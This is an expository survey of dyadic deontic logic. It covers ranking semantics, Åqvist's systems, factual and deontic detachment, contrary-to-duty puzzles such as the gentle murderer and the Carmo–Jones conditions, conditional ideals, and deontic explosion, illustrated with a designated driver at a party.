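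The limit assumption is meant to rule out endless series of better and better A-worlds. Its weaker form, limitedness, says that there is a best A-world whenever A is possible. When "best" means maximal, the stronger form is smoothness. Limitedness alone doesn't always rule out an endless series, because a single A-world that isn't comparable with any world in the series is unbeaten and so counts as best.

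Lewis thought endless improvement was a serious possibility and changed the truth condition instead. On his version, O(B/A) is true when some world where A and B both hold is better than every world where A holds and B does not. The late guest ought to leave before five past midnight, since leaving at four minutes past is better than leaving at any time from five past onwards, and she has no duty to stay until dawn. But she also ought to leave before one minute past, before one second past, and so on without end. She can comply with any one of these duties, but not with all of them, whatever time after midnight she leaves. This result is odd, but much more acceptable than a duty to do everything.

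If there are finitely many worlds and the ranking is transitive and compares every pair of them, the two truth conditions differ only when the antecedent is impossible. In that case, Lewis counts every conditional obligation as false, while Hansson counts every one as true. Lewis says "the mind boggles" when asked what ought to be the case given that 0 = 1. He also shows that each version can be used to define the other.

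The limit assumption affects the logic only on Hansson's version, where cautious monotony fails without it, as Goble (2003) notes in *Preference Semantics for Deontic Logic Part I*. Adding the assumption to Lewis's version makes no further formulas valid. Goble also uses Lewis's pattern on rankings with gaps, to allow conflicts of obligation.

John Burgess and Craig Boutilier used a third truth condition, which works even when the ranking has gaps or worlds improve without end. B is obligatory given A if and only if, for every A-world w, there is an A-world v at least as good as w such that every A-world at least as good as v is a B-world. Parent shows that on reflexive and transitive rankings this condition preserves cautious monotony but not rational monotony.

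Cycles can also leave a group of worlds without a best member. If three hosts vote on how the guest should get home, one majority may prefer the taxi to the sofa, another the sofa to walking, and a third walking to the taxi, so each option loses to another. Sven Ove Hansson (not Bengt Hansson) has suggested counting one option as at least as good as another whenever a chain of comparisons leads from the first to the second, which makes the three options equally good.

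### Åqvist's systems

Hansson described his three systems by their rankings and gave no axioms for them. He also barred formulas that put one O inside another or mix duties with plain facts. The Swedish logician Lennart Åqvist lifted these restrictions and rebuilt the systems as E, F and G. Parent later added a system between F and G.

- **E** contains aggregation, inheritance, reasoning by cases and O(A/A), among other principles.
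- **F** adds a ban on conflicts: if A is possible, O(B/A) excludes O(not-B/A).
- **F+(CM)** adds cautious monotony to F.
- **G** adds rational monotony to F, and cautious monotony then follows.

Parent's survey matches each system with the rankings on which its theorems, and no other formulas, are valid:

| Conditions on the ranking | Best = maximal | Best = optimal |
|---|---|---|
| None | E | E |
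| Limitedness | F | F |
| Smoothness | F+(CM) | F+(CM) |
| Smoothness and transitivity | F+(CM) | G |
| Smoothness, transitivity and comparability | G | G |

Adding comparability alone would not change any of the first three rows, which is surprising because it looks like a strong assumption. For E and F, Parent's proof replaces each world with infinitely many numbered copies. One copy counts as at least as good as another if its original was at least as good as the other's original, or if its own number is at least as high. Any two copies are therefore comparable, because their numbers are. If a world was at least as good as all its rivals, so is each of its copies. If a world was not at least as good as some rival, each of its copies is not at least as good as that rival's higher-numbered copies, so none of its copies is best. The new ranking therefore makes exactly the same formulas true.

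However, the new ranking is usually not transitive, and comparability does make a difference when transitivity is also required. On the maximal reading, requiring both strengthens the logic from F+(CM) to G, while requiring transitivity alone changes nothing. Philosophers and economists have argued for decades over whether "better than" is transitive and whether all outcomes are comparable. Someone who reads "best" as maximal and gives up either property loses only rational monotony in these systems, provided that smoothness is kept. Parent had already concluded in *Maximality vs. Optimality in Dyadic Deontic Logic* that the choice between the two readings matters less than one might expect.

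The survey left some cases open: in 2021 nobody had a complete set of axioms for rankings that are transitive but need not have best worlds, with "best" read as optimal. *Normative Conditional Reasoning as a Fragment of HOL* includes a newer system between F+(CM) and G, which it credits to a 2024 paper by Parent. The system's extra principle is disjunctive rationality: if "A or B" triggers an obligation, then A alone or B alone triggers it too. For example, if the guest ought not to drive after wine or beer, then she ought not to drive after wine, or she ought not to drive after beer.

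All four systems in the table are decidable, so an algorithm can determine whether any given formula is a theorem. For E, *Dyadic obligations* (2024) gives a proof method that produces either a proof or a countermodel, and the countermodels are small relative to the formula.

### Counterfactuals and defaults

The same truth condition is also used outside deontic logic. If we rank worlds by their similarity to the actual world, "B holds in all the top A-worlds" gives the meaning of the counterfactual "if A were the case, B would be". If we rank them by plausibility, it defines conditional belief, as van Benthem and colleagues point out. *LEGO-like Small-Model Constructions for Åqvist's Logics* (2024) notes that deontic logicians relax transitivity and smoothness, which people who study other conditionals seldom do.

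Lewis took many of his results on obligation from his work on counterfactuals, but he called the analogy between the two imperfect. No world is more similar to the actual world than the actual world itself, so if A is true and B would be true if A were, then B is true. But the actual world may be far from the best, so B may be false even if A is true and B ought to be true given A. Dagfinn Føllesdal and Risto Hilpinen had tried to bring the two closer by suggesting that the best A-worlds are those most similar to perfect worlds. Lewis doubted this because a rotting lily may be more like a perfect lily than a weed is and still smell worse than the weed.

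Default reasoning is about what normally holds, as in "birds fly". Researchers in artificial intelligence who studied it ranked worlds by how normal they are, and they gave cautious and rational monotony their names. Penguins are an exception to the rule about birds because they are unusual birds, whereas the emergency was an exception to the alcohol rule because worlds with emergencies are worse.

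This difference causes a problem when an exception is rare and harmless. Suppose that in a few worlds the guest's way home is a private track, where a drunk driver endangers nobody. These worlds are as good as any, so she drives in some of the best worlds where she has been drinking, which is enough to make O(not-d/a) false. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (2026) handles such exceptions with two rankings, one for normality and one for ideality, and treats abnormal worlds as irrelevant to whether the obligation holds.

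## What ought you to do once a duty has been broken?

The designated driver, who ought to have stayed sober, has had three glasses of wine. To know what she ought to do now, she has to infer an unconditional obligation from a conditional one, such as O(not-d/a). Logicians call this inference detachment, and it has two forms.

In factual detachment, we infer OB from A and O(B/A). For example, a driver ought not to drive if she has been drinking, and she has been drinking, so she ought not to drive. In deontic detachment, we infer OB from OA and O(B/A). She ought to stay sober, and she ought to drive if she is sober, so she ought to drive. People use factual detachment when they apply a rule to a situation, and deontic detachment when they plan an evening on the assumption that everyone will do what they ought to.

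Accepting both without limit leads to a contradiction:

1. O(not-a) and O(d/not-a) yield Od, by deontic detachment.
2. a and O(not-d/a) yield O(not-d), by factual detachment.
3. Od excludes O(not-d), by the ban on conflicts.

Chisholm's four sentences lead to the same result, so the two-place operator does not remove the contradiction by itself. Whether the contradiction remains depends on which kind of detachment is allowed.

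The ranking semantics validates deontic detachment, the inference from OA and O(B/A) to OB. If OA is true, the best worlds overall are all A-worlds. No world is better than these, so they are also among the best A-worlds, and if O(B/A) is true, B holds in them. Prakken and Sergot (1997), in *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations*, trace the result to the disputed principle O(A/A). By inheritance, O(B/A) yields O(A implies B/A), and O(not-A/not-A), an instance of the principle, yields O(A implies B/not-A). Reasoning by cases then yields O(A implies B), which together with OA yields OB.

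Factual detachment fails on the driver's own ranking. O(not-d/a) is true, but she drives in the best world overall, so O(not-d) is false and Od is true even when she has drunk wine. SDL also led to the bad conclusion that she ought to drive after drinking.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the logician J. A. van Eck described the problem in 1982 as a dilemma. We cannot take a conditional obligation seriously if it never leads to an unconditional one. But if it always does, two conditional obligations with opposite consequents contradict each other whenever both antecedents are true, even though such a pair need not be inconsistent.

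### Waiting until the matter is settled

The usual reply is that an obligation detaches only when its antecedent is settled, meaning that nobody can change it any more. Judith Decew argued for this in 1981 with the example of a promise. Suppose I am not going to keep my promise, and I ought to apologise if I don't. It doesn't follow that I ought to apologise, because as long as I can still keep the promise, I ought to keep it.

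Prakken and Sergot build this into the ranking semantics by ranking only the worlds that are still possible. If A is settled, all of these are A-worlds, so the best of them are the best A-worlds, and O(B/A) yields OB. Before the driver's first glass, all four combinations of drinking and driving are open to her, and she ought to drive. After the third glass, only the two worlds where she drinks remain. The one where she takes a taxi is better, so she ought not to drive.

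This is the right advice, but the duty to stay sober, O(not-a), no longer holds. Since she drinks in every remaining world, the logic now implies that she ought to have been drinking. Prakken and Sergot don't find it odd to call what can't be changed obligatory in this trivial sense. But without O(not-a), the logic no longer shows that she did anything wrong.

Van Eck's system avoids this by attaching a time to each obligation. Possible worlds form a branching tree, and those still possible at a given time share the same past. At seven o'clock the driver ought to stay sober and drive at midnight. At eleven, after the wine, she ought not to drive at midnight. These obligations don't conflict because they hold at different times. The system also represents her violation, since at seven she had a duty not to drink at nine, but she drank then.

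This solution has two gaps. One is that she can detach an obligation from a rule that holds at seven only if the rule still holds at eleven. This is an extra premise in a similar system that Daniel Rönnedal published in 2018, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows with its example of a broken promise.

Prakken and Sergot found the other gap. Suppose you ought to go to your neighbour's birthday party and later pay your taxes, and you skip the party. All the futures that used to be ideal are now out of reach, so a new set replaces them. You should obviously still pay your taxes, but the semantics doesn't guarantee that you pay them in the new ideal futures, so skipping the party could remove your obligation to pay. Prakken and Sergot had earlier considered examples spread over time unproblematic, but this case changed their minds.

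### Gentle murder and white fences

James Forrester published a harder case in 1984. Killing is forbidden, but if you kill, you ought to kill gently. By factual detachment, a killer ought to kill gently. Killing gently is a way of killing, so by inheritance the killer ought to kill, which contradicts the prohibition.

Adding times to obligations doesn't solve this case, because the violation and the remedy are the same act. In van Eck's system, the worlds possible at a given moment share the past only up to that moment, so the killing is not yet settled while it happens. Once it is settled, so is whether it was gentle. The killer therefore never has an unconditional obligation to kill gently.

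One could block the argument by giving up inheritance, but Prakken and Sergot reply that someone who is told not to kill must be able to infer that they ought not to kill by strangling. The philosopher Héctor-Neri Castañeda proposed separating the acts people ought to perform from the circumstances in which they ought to perform them. This doesn't work for the gentle murderer, because the killing is both the act and the circumstance.

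Prakken and Sergot's own example involves no actions or sequence of events. The regulations for a holiday cottage state that there must be no fence, and that if there is a fence, it must be white. A ranking handles this easily: no fence is best, a white fence is second best and any other fence is worst. Both rules are then true, even of a cottage with a fence. They are consistent because factual detachment fails. If it held, a cottage with a fence ought to have a white fence, and therefore a fence, which contradicts the first rule.

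Prakken and Sergot conclude that O(B/A) on a ranking is a contextual obligation rather than an ordinary conditional one, because it describes what is required from the point of view of someone who takes A as given. An owner who has decided to keep the fence can use this obligation to find out what colour to paint it, but the fence is still prohibited. Even if it is white, the owner has to pay any fine for having it. If an exception allows fences at seaside cottages, however, their owners owe no fine.

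A variant of the rules resembles Chisholm's case: there must be no dog; if there is no dog, there must be no warning sign; if there is a dog, there must be a sign; and there is a dog. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy proves that these sentences are inconsistent in systems like Rönnedal's, which treat the present as settled along with the past. The ban alone is inconsistent with there being a dog, because the dog is there in every world that is still possible. Van Eck leaves the present open and so avoids the contradiction, but then the duty to put up a sign doesn't detach while the dog is there. A temporal logic therefore either rules out a duty that someone is breaking right now or yields no unconditional duty to respond to the breach.

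Prakken and Sergot would give the two rules about signs different logical forms. "If there is no dog, there must be no sign" is an ordinary conditional that allows factual detachment, whereas the rule for dog owners is contextual. This seems a serious drawback, because the alcohol rule would need one form for a guest who is free to drink and another for the designated driver, although the host tells them both the same thing.

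### Keep your promise and apologise for breaking it

Some systems avoid the contradiction in Chisholm's case and still produce a strange duty. Suppose you ought to keep your promise, and you ought to apologise if you break it. You break it. If the first duty remains in force, then:

1. O(you keep your promise).
2. O(you apologise), by factual detachment.
3. O(you keep your promise and apologise), by aggregation.

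The last line is consistent, since you could do both, but nobody ought to apologise for breaking a promise they have kept. Prakken and Sergot pointed out this problem, known as the pragmatic oddity. Saint-Croix and Thomason's argument, in which Jones ought both to help his neighbours and to tell them he isn't coming, follows the same pattern.

Jones and Pörn's 1985 system has a version of the problem. They gave each world ideal and sub-ideal alternatives, and let "it ought to be that A" mean that A holds in every ideal alternative and fails in at least one sub-ideal one. In *Models of the Chisholm set*, a term paper written in 1996, Kjos-Hanssen (2016) shows that if the man stays at home, then in every ideal alternative he goes to help, has a duty to announce his visit, and fails to announce it. The supposedly ideal worlds therefore contain a breach of duty.

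Restricted detachment prevents the oddity. While you can still keep the promise, the duty to apologise doesn't detach. Once you can no longer keep it, you no longer have a duty to do so, and so there is no such duty to combine with the duty to apologise.

### Ideal and actual obligations

José Carmo and Andrew Jones wanted a logic that gives both answers, what ideally ought to happen and what ought to happen now. They set requirements for any treatment of contrary-to-duty cases, seven in their first paper on the system and nine by 2002:

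1. The sentences are consistent.
2. They are logically independent.
3. All the conditional obligations have the same form.
4. The form of one sentence does not depend on the others.
5. The actual obligations are derivable.
6. The ideal obligations are derivable.
7. The logic can express that someone has violated a duty.
8. There is no pragmatic oddity.
9. The treatment also works for cases without any action or passage of time.

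They imposed the third requirement because the form of a sentence would otherwise depend on what happens to be a duty. Prakken and Sergot's treatment of the warning sign does not meet this requirement.

In Carmo and Jones's system, something is actually fixed if it cannot be otherwise given, among other things, what the people involved have decided to do. It is fixed in a stronger sense if different decisions could not have changed it either. Suppose the designated driver has decided to drink but hasn't started. Her drinking is actually fixed, but she could have decided to stay sober. She then has an ideal obligation to stay sober and drive, and an actual obligation not to drive. The two don't contradict each other because they are different kinds of obligation.

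Both forms of detachment hold with restrictions:

- **Restricted factual detachment:** if O(B/A) holds, A is actually fixed, and B and not-B are both still actually possible, then there is an actual obligation that B. Ideal obligations detach in the same way from what is fixed in the stronger sense.
- **Restricted deontic detachment:** if there is an ideal obligation that A, O(B/A) holds, and A and B could both be true whatever people have decided, then there is an ideal obligation that A and B. A parallel rule holds for actual obligations.

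The second rule yields "A and B" rather than B alone because deriving B from "A and B" would require inheritance, which these plain obligations lack. Carmo and Jones require that each obligation be possible to violate. With inheritance, any obligation would make logical truths obligatory too, and nobody can violate those.

The system also lets you add whatever is fixed to the content of an obligation. Kjos-Hanssen considers a world where war is actually fixed and there is an actual duty to see that old ladies get help crossing the street. The system then implies an actual duty to see that there is a war and that old ladies get this help.

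The system does solve the timeless cases. A killer who has decided to kill, but has not decided how, has an ideal obligation not to kill and an actual obligation to kill gently. The system also handles longer series of fallback rules. Suppose there should be no dog, but if there is a dog there should be a sign, and if there is a dog and no sign there should be a fence. Putting up a fence is an actual duty only if it is fixed that there is a dog and no sign, so a third kind of obligation is unnecessary.

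The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that the system meets all nine requirements but raises two objections. First, "ought" doesn't seem to have two meanings here, since the duty to keep a promise and the duty to apologise look like the same kind of duty, in force at different times. Second, deciding to break a duty shouldn't release anyone from it. A driver who has resolved to drink but hasn't started can change her mind, so she ought to stay sober. Yet under the system she has an actual obligation not to drive but none to stay sober.

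Carmo and Jones could reply that her ideal obligation still stands, but then she has an ideal obligation to drive and an actual obligation not to, and needs to know which to act on. They also can't easily say that decisions fix nothing, because the killer's decision produced the duty to kill gently. If that decision fixed nothing, the case would be as hard for them as it was for van Eck.

### Loud music and a grade of C

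The system has had a troubled history, because the conditions on its models have consequences that nobody wanted. In these models, a context is a set of worlds, and each context has a list of things that are obligatory in it. Three of the conditions caused most of the trouble:

- **5(b):** If two propositions are true in the same worlds of a context, then either both are obligatory there or neither is.
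- **5(d):** If B is obligatory in the context A, then "A implies B" is obligatory in every wider context.
- **5(e):** What is obligatory in a context is also obligatory in every narrower context where it is still possible.

Carmo and Jones had suggested adding 5(e) to the other conditions. Bjørn Kjos-Hanssen, who wrote a 1996 term paper under Jones at the University of Oslo, found a counterexample. Carmo and Jones responded in 2002 by weakening 5(c), their condition on aggregation. In *A conflict between some semantic conditions of Carmo and Jones* (2017), Kjos-Hanssen proved that 5(b), 5(d) and 5(e) cause the problem without any form of 5(c).

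To see how the proof works, suppose the designated driver ought to stay sober, and take something unrelated, such as whether the music is loud:

1. Her being sober is obligatory in the context of all worlds.
2. It is also obligatory in the context "she is sober or the music is quiet", by 5(e).
3. "She is sober or the music is loud" is obligatory in the context of all worlds, by 5(d). This is because "if she is sober or the music is quiet, then she is sober" is equivalent to it.
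4. "She is sober or the music is loud" is obligatory in the context where she has been drinking, by 5(e).
5. Loud music is obligatory in that context, by 5(b).

So if she drinks, the music ought to be loud, and by the same argument it also ought to be quiet. Carmo and Jones had seen that these three conditions might together cause a problem, but they kept all three in the 2013 version of their system.

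According to Kjos-Hanssen, the conditions come from two different ideas of obligation. Under the first, anything that holds in all the ideal worlds of a context is obligatory, which suits 5(d). Under the second, only the proposition true in exactly the ideal worlds is obligatory, which suits 5(e). He suggests keeping the first idea and weakening 5(e), so that the standard changes only when none of the old ideal worlds are left. Gabbay and Schlechta had already proposed repairs in *Critical analysis of the Carmo-Jones system of Contrary-to-Duty obligations* (2010).

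Carmo and Jones revised the system again in *Carmo and Jones' logic for contrary-to-duty obligations revised* (2022). In *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* (2026), Kjos-Hanssen derives another unwanted result from this version, using 5(b), 5(e) and a condition 5(f), which allows reasoning by cases. A student can get an A, B, C, D or F. Given that the grade is A or B, it ought to be A, and given that it is C or D, it ought to be C.

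1. Given A or B, the grade ought to be "A or C", by 5(b), since C is not among the options.
2. Given C or D, it ought to be "A or C", also by 5(b).
3. Given A, B, C or D, it ought to be "A or C", by 5(f).
4. Given B, C or D, it ought to be "A or C", by 5(e), since C is still possible.
5. Given B, C or D, it ought to be C, by 5(b).

A student who can't get an A therefore ought to get a C, even if a B is available. Kjos-Hanssen calls this a limited form of deontic explosion, in which one failure makes unrelated or unsuitable things obligatory.

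If we rank the grades in the usual order, every step is valid except the fourth. The best of B, C and D is B, so "A or C" is not obligatory once A is excluded. The fourth step of the argument about the music fails on a ranking for the same reason. Both steps use 5(e) to apply a duty in a context that contains none of the worlds that were best before. Rational monotony, the corresponding principle for rankings, applies only if at least one of those worlds remains.

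The same 2026 paper classifies all finite models of the strongest version of the 1997 system. In some of them nothing is obligatory, and in others only what is bound to be true anyway. In all the rest, exactly one world is forbidden, and the only duty is to avoid it. If the worlds are just the four combinations of drinking and driving, such a model can represent the guest who is free to drink, because only drunk driving is forbidden. But it cannot represent the designated driver, whose duty to stay sober excludes two worlds, even though this is a simple example of the contrary-to-duty obligations the system was made for.

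Kjos-Hanssen used the proof assistant Lean to check all the mathematical claims in the paper, including the derivation about grades, the classification and a proof that none of the five conditions of the 1997 system follows from the other four. One model of a duty with a fallback duty meets every condition on the list except 5(d) and 5(f), and another meets 5(b), 5(d) and 5(f).

People still use the earlier versions. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026), a paper on checking the reasoning of language models, adopts the 2013 system. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) recommends ready-made computer encodings of Carmo and Jones's logic and of Åqvist's for classroom use. Encodings with 5(b), 5(d) and 5(e) are likely to produce strange duties after a violation.

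### How bad worlds compare with good ones

Carmo and Jones concluded in 2002 that contrary-to-duty reasoning doesn't need a ranking of worlds, and conjectured that it depends mainly on what is settled. Prakken and Sergot thought that a ranking was essential, but that Hansson and Lewis had put too few constraints on it.

The complaint starts from three more rules for the holiday cottage: there must be no dog; there must be no sign; and if there is a dog, there must be a sign. The authorities have declared that none has exceptions. Prakken and Sergot think that these rules contradict each other on a natural reading, because a rule for dog owners should respect the other rules in force. The rules are consistent if they are read as describing a ranking of worlds, since the best worlds have neither a dog nor a sign, and the best worlds with a dog can still have a sign. Prakken and Sergot accept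 that this reading is coherent, but they also want a logic for the reading on which the rules conflict.

The underlying problem is that a ranking can order the bad worlds in any way. Suppose the designated driver ought to stay sober and also ought to thank her host. Once she has been drinking, she should presumably still thank him. But a ranking can place the worlds where she drinks and leaves without thanking him above those where she drinks and thanks him. Both duties still hold on this ranking, because she stays sober and thanks him in the best worlds. The semantics does not require worlds where she breaks one duty to be better than worlds where she breaks both.

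Prakken and Sergot proved that no principle of the form they wanted could make every duty survive the violation of an unrelated one. They had earlier tried to add such a principle. Suppose the driver does exactly one of two things, staying sober or thanking her host. This doesn't settle which duty she breaks, so by the principle both survive. She then ought to do both, given that she does exactly one, which is impossible.

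They next tried building the ranking from the obligations themselves. One world is better than another if the other violates all the same obligations and at least one more. Obligations for wider contexts take precedence, and those for narrower contexts break ties. This makes the three rules about dogs and signs inconsistent, as intended, but it also makes the rules in the gentle murderer example inconsistent. If you ought not to kill, then by inheritance you ought not to kill gently, which conflicts with "if you kill, kill gently".

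Prakken and Sergot's solution is to count only obligations that someone has explicitly stated. "No dogs" and "if there is a dog, it must be a poodle" are consistent. Prakken and Sergot think that adding "no poodles" makes the rules inconsistent, even though it already follows from "no dogs". Stating an implied rule can therefore change whether a set of rules is consistent. They adopted this idea only after avoiding it for as long as they could.

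If "stay sober" and "thank your host" are the only stated rules, the driver who has been drinking still ought to thank her host. Now suppose the host adds a rule that she must stay sober or leave without a word. Since she has been drinking, she breaks the new rule if she thanks him and the rule about thanking if she leaves silently. Neither world is better than the other, so she no longer has a duty to thank him. The reasoning is nonmonotonic, because adding a premise has removed an obligation that followed before.

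## Why do two conditional ideals fail to add up when preferences conflict?

The host's extra rule showed that duties do not always add up. Logicians use the word "conjunction" for at least three different operations, so it helps to be clear about what we are adding.

The simplest rule for combining conditional obligations is aggregation, which joins two consequents under one antecedent. It derives O(B and C/A) from O(B/A) and O(C/A), and it holds on any ranking.

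We can also try to combine two rules with different antecedents, inferring O(B and D/A and C) from O(B/A) and O(D/C). Suppose that guests who have been drinking ought not to drive, and that the last guest to leave ought to lock the door. It seems to follow that if the last guest to leave has been drinking, she ought to lock the door and not drive. The conclusion is sensible, but to reach it we first strengthen both antecedents to "A and C" and then aggregate the resulting obligations. Since aggregation always holds on a ranking, any failure must come from the strengthening.

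Two conditional ideals can fail to add up even when a person could easily do what both recommend. Suppose you ought to take a tablet if you have a fever and a syrup if you have a cough, but taking them together makes people ill. If you have both a fever and a cough, you shouldn't take both medicines.

The remaining operation combines two incompatible demands, OA and O(not-A), into O(A and not-A). This is aggregation again, but here nobody can do what the conclusion requires.

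The guest has two rules, "if you have had alcohol, do not drive" and "if someone needs hospital at once, drive". They raise both problems because their antecedents differ and their consequents contradict each other.

### Eight worlds with penalties

Let h now mean that someone needs hospital at once. We can rank the eight worlds by giving each a penalty, where a lower number is better:

| Situation | She does not drive | She drives |
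|---|---|---|
| Neither alcohol nor emergency | 0 | 0 |
| Alcohol only | 1 | 5 |
| Emergency only | 4 | 1 |
| Alcohol and emergency | 4 | 6, 3 or 4 |

Only the order of the numbers matters. The last cell has three values because three hosts might disagree about how bad it is to drive drunk to a hospital.

All three hosts accept both rules. In the best world where she drinks, the penalty is 1 and she doesn't drive, so O(not-d/a) is true. In the best world with an emergency, the penalty is also 1 and she drives, so O(d/h) is true. The last cell doesn't affect either rule as long as its number is above 1.

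The number in the last cell determines whether she ought to drive when she has been drinking and someone needs to go to hospital. A host who puts 6 thinks she ought not to drive, since not driving has a 4 and 4 is better than 6. A host who puts 3 thinks she ought to drive. If the host puts 4, the two options tie and she may do either. The two rules are consistent with all three answers, so they don't imply any of them.

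O(not-d/a) concerns only the best worlds where she drinks, and none of those contains an emergency. On this reading the two rules are consistent, but they don't tell her whether to drive if she has drunk and there is an emergency. One could read the rule more strongly, as a local preference that covers every case of drinking: whatever else is true, it is better that she doesn't drive. But the emergency rule, read the same way, requires the opposite preference when she has drunk and there is an emergency, so no ranking satisfies both.

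(The penalty of 1 for wine and a taxi implies that she ought to stay sober. For a guest who is free to drink, we could lower it to 0, and both rules and all three verdicts would stay the same.)

### What the two rules do imply

The rules do have one joint consequence, and it is not about driving. Suppose that the ranking is transitive, that all worlds are comparable, and that drinking and an emergency can occur together. Then at least one of O(not-h/a) and O(not-a/h) is true. The proof uses rational monotony, which Parent shows to be valid on such rankings:

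1. Suppose neither is true. Then P(h/a) and P(a/h) are both true.
2. P(h/a) and O(not-d/a) yield O(not-d/a and h), by rational monotony.
3. P(a/h) and O(d/h) yield O(d/a and h), again by rational monotony.
4. Lines 2 and 3 yield O(d and not-d/a and h), by aggregation.
5. So she both drives and doesn't drive in every best world with alcohol and an emergency. There is at least one such world, by the limit assumption, so this is a contradiction.

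With the penalties in the table, both O(not-h/a) and O(not-a/h) are true. But if wine and a taxi have a penalty of 0, and driving to the hospital has a penalty of 1 whether she is drunk or sober, then O(not-h/a) is true and O(not-a/h) is false.

In English, the result is that either nobody ought to need a hospital if the guest has been drinking, or the guest ought to be sober if somebody needs a hospital. The host said neither of these things. Both may sound acceptable because emergencies are unwelcome and sober drivers are useful, but the problem also arises with more neutral conditions. Suppose an office requires a tie on Fridays and forbids one on the first of the month. By the same proof, either it ought not to be the first of the month if it is Friday, or it ought not to be Friday if it is the first of the month, though no employee would read the dress code that way.

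Someone who reads the rules as conditional ideals can reply that on a Friday that is also the first, people break one of the rules whatever they wear, so it is not so strange that the best Fridays fall on other dates. But the employer may consider such Fridays as good as any other day, with or without a tie. The best Fridays then include one without a tie and the best firsts include one with a tie, so both rules are false, although the employer has not withdrawn either.

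The result therefore seems acceptable for ideals and wrong for rules. In *The Varieties of Permission* (2013), Sven Ove Hansson separates rules from statements about what is obligatory or permitted in a particular situation, and notes that English uses the same words for both. In one of his examples, Xiu-xiu has a blue shirt and is permitted to read classified documents. Hansson accepts "if she has a blue shirt, she may read the documents" as an awkward but correct statement about her situation, although there is obviously no such rule. He expects rules to have a much weaker logic, and thinks the interesting questions are about what follows from a whole body of rules together with a situation.

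We can also avoid the result by giving up comparability and reading "best" as "unbeaten". Suppose that wine and a taxi on a quiet evening is better than driving drunk to the hospital, and that driving there sober is better than drinking and then leaving the friend on the floor. These four outcomes are otherwise not comparable, but all are better than drunk driving without an emergency and sober neglect of the friend. Both rules are then true, and so are P(h/a) and P(a/h). But this host can't say that an evening with wine and a friend left on the floor is worse than one with wine and an uneventful taxi ride. Any host who avoids the result this way has the same problem, because P(h/a) and O(not-d/a) require some evening of neglect after drinking to be unbeaten among all the evenings with alcohol. This problem seems serious enough to reject the approach.

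In a closely related result, which *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* calls the fallacy of the prohibited exception, the circumstances that make an exception to a rule turn out to be forbidden.

### From one conflict to everything

On a ranking, the guest in the bottom row of the table has at most one of the two duties. Many people would describe her differently: she ought to drive, because her friend needs a hospital, and she ought not to drive, because she is drunk. SDL bans this description outright. The obvious response is to drop the ban, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this is not enough. Let b be "she burns the curtains":

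1. Od. She ought to drive.
2. O(not-d). She ought not to drive.
3. O(d or b), from line 1 by inheritance, because "d" implies "d or b".
4. O((d or b) and not-d), from lines 2 and 3 by aggregation.
5. Ob, from line 4 by inheritance, because if she does one of the two things and doesn't drive, she burns the curtains.

Any other sentence could replace b, so one conflict makes everything obligatory, a result called deontic explosion. A shorter way to derive it is to aggregate lines 1 and 2 into O(d and not-d), since a contradiction implies everything. Refusing to aggregate duties that nobody can fulfil together would block this shorter derivation but not the longer one, because line 4 requires her to burn the curtains and not drive, which is possible.

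The steps also resemble good everyday reasoning, and Nair's *Consequences of Reasoning with Conflicting Obligations* supports them with two cases. In the first, drivers ought to drive at less than fifty miles per hour, so they ought to drive at less than a hundred. This follows by inheritance, the principle used in line 3. In the second, Smith's country requires him to fight in the army or perform public service, and his religion requires him not to fight. He therefore ought to perform public service, which follows in the same way as line 5.

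Nair then shows that four assumptions are enough to produce the explosion. The first two are that the logic accepts the patterns "O(A), so O(A or B)" and "O(A or B) and O(not-A), so O(B)". The other two are that new premises never remove a conclusion and that derived conclusions can serve as premises for further derivations. Nair regards these last two as part of what it means for something to follow logically, and so concludes that no logic in this strict sense can keep both patterns and avoid explosion. An account of reasoning might still do so if it were nonmonotonic, meaning that new premises could remove a conclusion. Other logicians give up aggregation or inheritance instead, or change the logic of "not".

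Explosion would make obligations useless for deciding what to do. If everything is obligatory, the guest ought to call a taxi, ought not to call one, and ought to burn the curtains, and has no reason to treat these differently.

The ranking semantics prevents all this earlier, by allowing two duties with the same antecedent to conflict only if the antecedent is impossible, such as that the guest both has and hasn't been drinking. Suppose O(B/A) and O(not-B/A) are both true. Then B both holds and fails in every best A-world, so there are no best A-worlds. By the limit assumption, there are then no A-worlds at all.

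This prevents explosion by ruling out the guest's conflict. Whoever fills in the last cell of the table has already decided either what she ought to do or that it doesn't matter what she does.

### Duties that clash only as a group

Duties can conflict as a group even when any two of them are compatible. Suppose the guest is sober and has promised three friends a lift, but her car has only two free seats. Each promise gives her a duty, and she can fulfil any two of these duties but not all three.

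Goble notes in *Prima Facie Norms, Normative Conflicts, and Dilemmas* (2013) that a ban on conflicts between two duties does not exclude a group of duties that can be met in pairs but not all together, even with inheritance. If she ought to take Ann, and taking Ann leaves one seat, then by inheritance she ought not to take both Ben and Carla. This contradicts her other duties only once we aggregate the duty to take Ben and the duty to take Carla into a duty to take both. Checking duties pair by pair can therefore miss conflicts.

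The groups can be much larger. In the preface paradox, which David Makinson published in 1965, an author believes every claim in a long book, having checked each one, but also believes that a book of that length must contain a mistake. Lissia and Sprenger (2024), in *The Epistemic and the Deontic Preface Paradox*, give a version about duties. Laura is a historian whose perfectionism makes her miserable. Her therapist, who has an excellent record with such patients, tells her to put one deliberate mistake into her new book. One mistake among so many claims will hardly affect the book's value, and the exercise will probably help her, so she ought to include one. But every claim in the book is an important finding, so for each one, it seems that she ought to report it correctly.

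Suppose the book has three claims, and let r1, r2 and r3 mean that she reports the first, second and third correctly. She seems to have four duties: O(r1), O(r2), O(r3) and O(not-r1 or not-r2 or not-r3). She can fulfil any three of them but not all four. Aggregation combines them into a duty to do something impossible.

Giving up aggregation doesn't solve the problem if we keep axiom K, which Lissia and Sprenger describe as modus ponens for obligations:

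1. O(r3 implies (r2 implies not-r1)). This is the duty to include a mistake, written in an equivalent form.
2. O(r2 implies not-r1), from line 1 and O(r3), by K.
3. O(not-r1), from line 2 and O(r2), by K.
4. O(r1) excludes O(not-r1), by the ban on conflicts.

With more claims, the derivation just has more steps.

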